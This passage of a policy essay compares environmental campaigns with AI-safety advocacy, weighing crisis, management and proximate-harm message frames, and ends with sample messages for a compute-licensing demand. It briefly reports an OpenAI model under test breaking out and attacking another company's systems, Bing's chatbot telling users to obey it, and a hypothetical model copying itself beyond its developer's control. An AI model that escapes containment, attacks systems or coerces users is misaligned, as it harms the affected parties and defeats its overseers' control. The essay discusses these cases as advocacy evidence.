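Surveys are even worse at measuring organisation. A campaign needs people who will book halls and come back after losing a vote, which takes far more commitment than signing a petition. Such people are rare, so an average over 3,000 adults can easily miss them. Suppose a message about extinction bores 95 people in a hundred and persuades one to give up her job for the cause. It would come last in every test described here, but it might still recruit a movement's staff. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* acknowledges that people already in AI safety were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and treats them as unusual.

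Several of the researchers also have a stake in the results. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* comes from a campaign agency and two foundations that work on AI policy, and it recommends the kind of campaign that such organisations run. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, Social Change Lab offered to advise at least two AI advocacy groups on their messages. Its founder used to work with Extinction Rebellion. One of its donors, the Climate Emergency Fund, has also funded many of the disruptive climate groups that the lab's research tends to defend. These interests don't make the findings wrong, but registering a study in advance controls only the analysis. The researchers still decide how to word each message, and a lab with roots in the climate movement may write better paragraphs about the environment than about superintelligence.

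Politicians may also respond differently from the public. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, took the theme that did worst in the public tests to the British Parliament. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, ControlAI had no contacts there in December 2024. Sixteen months later, about three advisers had persuaded 125 parliamentarians from different parties to sign a statement recognising the risk of extinction and calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI. The assessment ranks this among the fastest and cheapest campaigns of its kind in recent British politics, but it also declares a potential conflict of interest.

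A politician gives up little by signing a statement, much as a voter does by signing a petition, and Britain still has no such rules. The advisers' persistence may also have mattered more than their subject. To show that the extinction message made the difference, someone would have to compare these politicians with similar ones who had attended as many meetings about jobs.

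## Which lessons carry over to AI

Experiments don't last as long as campaigns, so campaigns are still the best evidence of how well a message works over years. The two tables below compare the environmental cases with AI. The first covers what people heard and saw, and the second who was involved and what the results were.

| Case | Main frame | Visible harm | Named target | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
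| National forests | Management, with warnings of a timber famine | Stripped land, fires | Timber and power monopolies | Coal, steel, concrete |
| Hetch Hetchy | Sacred beauty | A valley about to flood | San Francisco's dam | Water from outside the park |
| DDT | Crisis and proximate harm | Dead birds | Chemical companies | Other insecticides |
| Laws of 1970 to 1973 | Mostly proximate harm, some crisis | Smog, oil, foul rivers | Carmakers and other polluters | Catalytic converters, sewage works |
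| Population and growth | Crisis | Hunger, mostly abroad | Large families, growth itself | Contraception; none for growth |
| Ozone | A forecast of skin cancer, then management | None at first, later a measured hole | CFCs in spray cans | Pump sprays, new refrigerants |
| Climate | Management, then increasingly crisis | Slight at first, now heat and floods | Fossil fuel companies | Costly for decades, now often cheap |
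| AI | Crisis and proximate harm | Fake images, power bills; no catastrophe | A few AI companies | None for the most capable models |

| Case | Producers | Party alliances | Policy result | Backlash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National forests | Thousands | A Republican president against western politicians | Lasting forests and agency | Congress curbed the president's power |
| Hetch Hetchy | One city | Both parties divided | The dam went ahead | Little |
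| DDT | A few makers, many users | Neither party owned the issue | American ban after ten years | Industry campaign, later the malaria charge |
| Laws of 1970 to 1973 | Thousands, but few carmakers | Both parties | Strong, lasting laws | Sagebrush Rebellion, "wise use" |
| Population and growth | Everyone | Some early support in both | Voluntary clinics in America; alarm helped to excuse coercion in India | Lasting ridicule |
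| Ozone | Five American makers | Both parties | Worldwide treaty | Brief industry resistance |
| Climate | Thousands, with billions of users | Both at first, then Democrats | Measures that the next president reverses | Countermovement, partisan split |
| AI | A handful at the frontier | No settled split yet | Reporting rules in two states | Super PACs, the "doomer" label |

### Patterns and exceptions

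Both successful and failed environmental campaigns used alarming warnings. Carson warned that pesticides might make the earth unfit for life, and the United States eventually banned DDT. Ehrlich's warnings were just as frightening, but most of what he proposed for America never became law. The demands that succeeded were usually more modest than the fears behind them, and officials could check compliance by measuring grams of carbon monoxide per mile or tonnes of CFCs. Precise demands could still fail, as the energy tax of 1993 did.

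Strong policy usually followed harm that people could see or scientists could measure. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans was an exception, because it came seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. Producers accepted regulation more easily when they had something else to sell. But carmakers had no car that met the 1975 emissions target when Congress set it, and Republicans have not returned to supporting climate policy even though solar power is now cheap. Measures that both parties voted for tended to last, but so did the "midnight forests" that Theodore Roosevelt reserved because Congress was about to stop him.

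Opponents mostly complained about cost, lost business and distant officials. Ehrlich is the exception here, because his critics still attack the forecast itself.

Seven cases, nearly all American, can't show which of these conditions mattered most, especially since the conditions tended to occur together. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had few producers and available substitutes, and both parties supported the campaign against them, so its success is equally good evidence that each of the three conditions mattered.

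### Copying the climate movement

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made the boldest case for imitating environmentalism in *I am Bing, and I am evil* (The Intrinsic Perspective, February 2023), published after Microsoft's new chatbot began telling users to obey it. He asks readers to imagine someone in 1970 who was sure that climate change was dangerous, when no workable plan existed and it was easy to think of reasons why countries would never cooperate. Hoel thinks activism was still the right response, and that AI campaigners should likewise begin with "panic, lobbying, and outrage" and work out the plans later. He expects exaggeration and corny jokes along the way but rules out violence.

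In 1970, public anger about the environment had a specific bill to support, because Muskie had drafted one with limits and deadlines. The environmental laws of that year are therefore a poor model for outrage without a plan. Much later, the Inflation Reduction Act also had detailed plans behind it. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 Second Thoughts essay that recommends patience and hopeful messages, credits much of that law's detail to organisations that had spent years working on policy and getting to know politicians' staff. Most of the law's tax credits were still repealed despite this good drafting, so patience has limits too.

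Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab admires the climate movement's variety of approaches more than its panic. She told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that some groups tried to change how the whole public thought, while others became activist shareholders in energy companies or helped to elect green candidates. These groups could disagree about almost everything else because they all wanted to slow and reverse warming. Her lab also thinks that Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads, made home insulation a much more prominent issue, and that moderate groups then won policy changes.

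AI campaigners have no such common goal. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes a small movement divided between people who work on immediate harms and people who work on extinction. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the problem. He mentioned the dispute over how much water data centres use. But a coalition can manage without a shared philosophy if its members want the same law. As a partial answer, PauseAI US accepts members with any worry about AI as long as they support a pause. The League of Women Voters built its clean water coalition in much the same way.

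A movement also needs to exist before a galvanising event happens. In 2025 Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, written by Rogers's organisation, observed that most people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it, and that no disaster had yet galvanised them. It argued that such events amplify existing movements rather than create new ones. Coxon's resignation partly tested this. PauseAI was there to sign people up, but only a small fraction of those who signed up marched.

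### Two parties or one long fight

In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger mainly recommends making allies in both American parties, including congressional staff and analysts at conservative think tanks, and continuing to try after the parties start to split. He says that as late as 1995, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism. He suggests that Gore might have made his film less divisive by working with a Republican such as McCain or Arnold Schwarzenegger. He also warns against "mission creep", in which a group takes up its allies' other causes and loses everyone who disagrees with any of them.

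*I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), a LessWrong essay by a campaign manager for Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, challenges this approach. It argues that any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction will also reduce AI companies' profits, so the companies will fight it however tactful the campaigners are. The essay therefore presents AI safety as a fight against corporate power and connects it with disputes over health benefits, jobs and chatbots in schools. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben already makes a similarly broad argument in *A human environmentalism* (McKibben, 2026), which gives pollution from data centres, lost jobs, the risk of mass death and a loss of human meaning as reasons to shut AI down.

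The industry will probably fight, as fossil fuel companies did, but that is a reason to seek Republican allies rather than give up on them. Bannon and Blackburn also distrust technology companies, so hostility to corporate power may be one of the few themes that work in both parties. It will stop working if campaigners add causes until their list looks like one party's platform. Heninger acknowledges that he relies on a single case and that fossil fuel companies deserve more of the blame than environmentalists. But his advice is easy to follow, and campaigners lose little if he has overestimated what it can achieve.

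### What a movement can do when it wins

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, worries about the damage that a large movement can do. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), he claims that environmentalists caused climate change by blocking nuclear power. He also blames them for legal obstacles to clean energy and for opposing geoengineering (deliberate intervention to cool the planet) and golden rice (a crop engineered to supply vitamin A). He calls these claims deliberately provocative and asks his audience to take them at about 80 per cent strength.

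One reader replied that oil, gas and coal companies were already causing climate change when they sold their fuel. The history of American reactors also counts against Ngo's argument. Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, largely because costs had soared and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Lawsuits and stricter rules added to the costs but do not explain the slower growth in demand. Germany supports his argument better. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that its closure of reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more and polluted the air.

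Environmentalists did not cause climate change, but some of them kept opposing a technology that would have reduced it. In an earlier discussion, Ngo feared that AI campaigners would reject the most productive safety research because it helps companies look responsible, much as some environmentalists oppose carbon capture. Another participant answered that environmentalists had also built wide coalitions, passed national laws and steered hundreds of billions of dollars into clean technology. Both descriptions of environmentalists are accurate. AI campaigners can lower the risk Ngo describes by saying in advance what would make them drop an objection.

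In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht argues that AI safety is the wrong subject for a mass movement. Leicht points out that the useful policies keep changing as the technology does, while members often treat a change of goal as betrayal. A movement formed around a pause at GPT-4's level would now be defending an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Leicht expects an AI safety movement to drift towards easier causes, partly because it would have no similar way to measure a fall in the risk of extinction.

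Leicht also worries that organised support will look fake. He thinks senators abandoned the ban on state AI laws because they believed the opposition was genuine. A programme like the eight-week fellowship described in the Philadelphia Inquirer could make them doubt that. It required online creators, some of them former climate activists, to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. He prefers narrow groups with an obvious stake, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

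His point about changing demands is weaker than it looks, because environmental campaigners faced the same problem and left the details to others. The EPA set the limit for carbon monoxide, and members of the Montreal Protocol could vote to speed up its timetable. An AI movement could similarly ask for an agency that can revise the limits it sets. Leicht's worry about drift is harder to answer. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites research that credits nearly 300 interest groups with measurable policy outcomes since 1945, but this does not resolve the worry. Those groups may have got what they wanted because it was easy to tell when a government had met their demands.

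### Frontier panic and false cliffs

In *Frontier Panic* (Palladium, 2026), the geographer Stephanie Wakefield argues that AI alarm has replaced climate alarm. Climate scientists defined a "safe operating space for humanity", and one of them, Johan Rockström, compared humanity to a man at the edge of Victoria Falls. AI companies now talk of capability thresholds and dangerous "frontier models". In both cases, she argues, experts place a catastrophe beyond some line and claim authority over everyone who might cross it. She accepts that AI carries real risks but is more afraid of losing the freedom to experiment. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* also likens the two debates, because people in both fear irreversible change and some expect an apocalypse.

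The likeness cannot show that either danger is imaginary. Molina and Rowland also warned of a future catastrophe and wanted limits on a useful product, and they were right. Wakefield's point about power is stronger, because a licensing system does let a small group decide who may build what, and the largest companies may find it easiest to comply with.

*Notes from the other existential risk* also objects to imaginary lines, but its writer, a climate campaigner, wants AI campaigners to succeed. The writer thinks it was a mistake to treat 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, and that people are repeating it when they argue about when "artificial general intelligence" will arrive. The essay also says that constant fear produced denial and helplessness, and that campaigners were wrong to treat adapting to climate change as surrender. Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness" in 1992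 but had changed his mind by 2008.

This is good advice for fraud, hacking and lost jobs, which get worse gradually and which people can prepare for. It may be bad advice for loss of control, which could lead to extinction and leave no one to adapt. Second Thoughts agrees that most AI risks have no clear threshold but makes an exception for the point at which AI could escape human control, though nobody knows where that point is. The evidence on fear is also more mixed than the campaigner suggests, since alarming messages were effective in experiments at getting people to share and click.

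### Six differences from the environmental cases

AI has few leading developers, whereas billions of people burn fossil fuels. Hoel, a climate campaigner, cites George Orwell's 1945 observation that the atom bomb would spread more freely if it were as cheap as an alarm clock rather than as costly as a battleship. While the best AI models remain expensive to build, governments can negotiate with a handful of companies, as they did over CFCs, and this favours a management frame. The advantage may not last. Hoel quotes researchers at GovAI, a research organisation, who argue that controlling which systems exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

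The expected benefits of AI also favour a management frame. *Notes from the other existential risk* observes that nobody promised fossil fuels would cure cancer. This overstates the contrast, since fossil fuels heated homes and ran hospitals, but AI's supporters can always point to a future benefit that a ban would prevent. DDT is a closer match, and a campaigner who wants to stop only the most dangerous training should say which uses of AI would continue, as clearly as Carson did for insecticides.

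Rivalry between states makes warnings from abroad less useful. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, recalls that Chinese leaders long resisted binding climate limits, and that some commentators called the whole subject a western "low-carbon conspiracy". A turning point came when twelve Chinese agencies spent four years studying the effects on China itself and reported in 2006 that worsening drought already threatened the country's food supply. Chan thinks that Chinese officials could take large-scale AI risks seriously in the same way without believing that superintelligence is near. This favours a management frame, or a proximate-harm frame built on local evidence. But China also stood to gain economically from acting on climate, because it imports much of its oil and gas and now makes most of the world's solar panels. Nobody has yet found a comparable way to profit from holding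 back AI.

The best argument for a crisis frame is that time is short. The DDT ban took ten years and the ozone treaty thirteen. *What AI governance can learn from climate* warns that AI is moving faster and leaves less time to act. If the people who expect dangerous systems within a few years are right, even a well-run campaign could finish too late if it is slow. In these cases, only public alarm made Congress hurry. But urgency helps only if someone has a bill ready, as Muskie did.

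AI has done little visible damage on the scale that campaigners fear, which is a reason to talk about more immediate harms. Second Thoughts adds that warming is measurable while AI risk mostly is not, and that another year without an apocalypse is not much of a news story. Tests and incident reports could provide some of the evidence for AI risk that the measurements at Halley Bay provided for ozone loss, but they will be easier to dispute. After an OpenAI model attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, some people objected that the testers had deliberately switched off the model's guardrails.

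The oddest difference from environmentalism is that AI companies issue the warnings themselves. Steffen (2026), in *Is AI digital coal?*, asks readers to imagine Exxon boasting in 1972 that its oil would melt the ice caps. He suspects, as others do, that some of the warnings are a sales pitch. Second Thoughts had seen the same candour as an advantage, since few people in the oil industry used to admit there was a problem. Both can be right, because the warnings are good evidence that informed people are afraid but tell us little about what those people want. A crisis frame therefore works best for speakers with no stake in the companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism, one of the main sources of such speakers, has grown too close to the industry to lead. Executives are more credible when they use a management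 frame, provided they also support a rule that binds their own company.

### Dates and honesty

Predicting a date for extinction is even riskier for a forecaster than predicting dates for famine was for Ehrlich. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2030, another gives 10 per cent, and a listener trusts the two equally. The first has given survival a 10 per cent chance and the second has given it 90, so if people are still alive in 2031, the listener should trust the second forecaster nine times as much as the first. Survival would not prove the first forecaster wrong, though many people would say it did.

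Predicting a date for human extinction can only damage a forecaster's credibility, because no one would be left to record that the prediction was right. Predictions about earlier events can be tested more fairly. For example, a campaigner could predict when a model will first copy itself beyond its developer's control, and say what it would mean if that had not happened by then. Heninger thinks experts can state their uncertainty in numbers without losing the public's trust. The study he cites, by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, found only a small loss of trust, mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words.

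One objection to all this advice about frames is that people should just say what they believe. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone but talks only about jobs, because jobs did better in a survey, is misleading the audience about why the demand matters. The deception can also backfire. A politician who thinks a bill is about jobs may accept an amendment that protects jobs and removes the limits on training. AI Impacts also warns that being caught in a deception damages trust far more than clumsy wording does.

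But honesty does not require every speaker to open with the worst case. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* objects to few of the arguments about catastrophe and mainly disputes where they belong in the message. A doctor may begin with the symptom that brought the patient in, as long as the diagnosis follows. A fair test of honesty is whether listeners would feel cheated if they later heard the speaker talking to colleagues. Hoel's tolerance for exaggeration fails this test, as does using the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to describe a risk that the speaker privately puts at 5 per cent.

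### One demand in three frames

Take a single demand: no company may train an AI system above a set amount of computing power until a public agency has approved its safety tests, and the agency reviews the limit every year. A campaigner could introduce it in a management frame:

> Drug companies need approval before they sell a new medicine, and airlines need it before they fly a new kind of aircraft. The companies that build the most powerful AI should have to meet a similar standard.

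In a crisis frame, it might begin like this:

> The people building these systems say the systems could kill us all, and admit they don't know how to prevent it. If they get this wrong, we won't be able to try again.

And with a proximate harm:

> In July an AI system that OpenAI was testing broke out and attacked another company's computers. The next one could get into your hospital or your bank.

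Opponents of the management message will call the agency red tape and say that its licences protect big companies from small ones. Wakefield would add that the agency lets experts decide who may experiment. These objections are about the agency's design, and a good bill can answer some of them, for instance by exempting small developers. The greater danger is that nobody outside the field will care enough to defend the limit when the industry asks Congress to postpone it.

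If campaigners present AI as a crisis, critics will call them "doomers", call the danger a "hoax", and suspect that the message is advertising. Listeners may also raise Soares's question about timid proposals and ask why the campaigners want a licence instead of a ban. The message will become less persuasive with each year that passes without a disaster, and a few listeners may decide that the emergency excuses violence.

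OpenAI can give a narrower reply to the hacking message, saying that it had weakened the model's safeguards for the test and has since fixed its security, so training can continue. A message about jobs would probably stir more people, but it would fit this demand badly, because the models already on sale would keep replacing workers whatever the agency decided. Opponents could also offer retraining instead of the limit. The hacking message at least describes something that happened, and it leads naturally to the larger fear, because a system that its makers cannot contain during a test is a small example of what people who warn about extinction have in mind.
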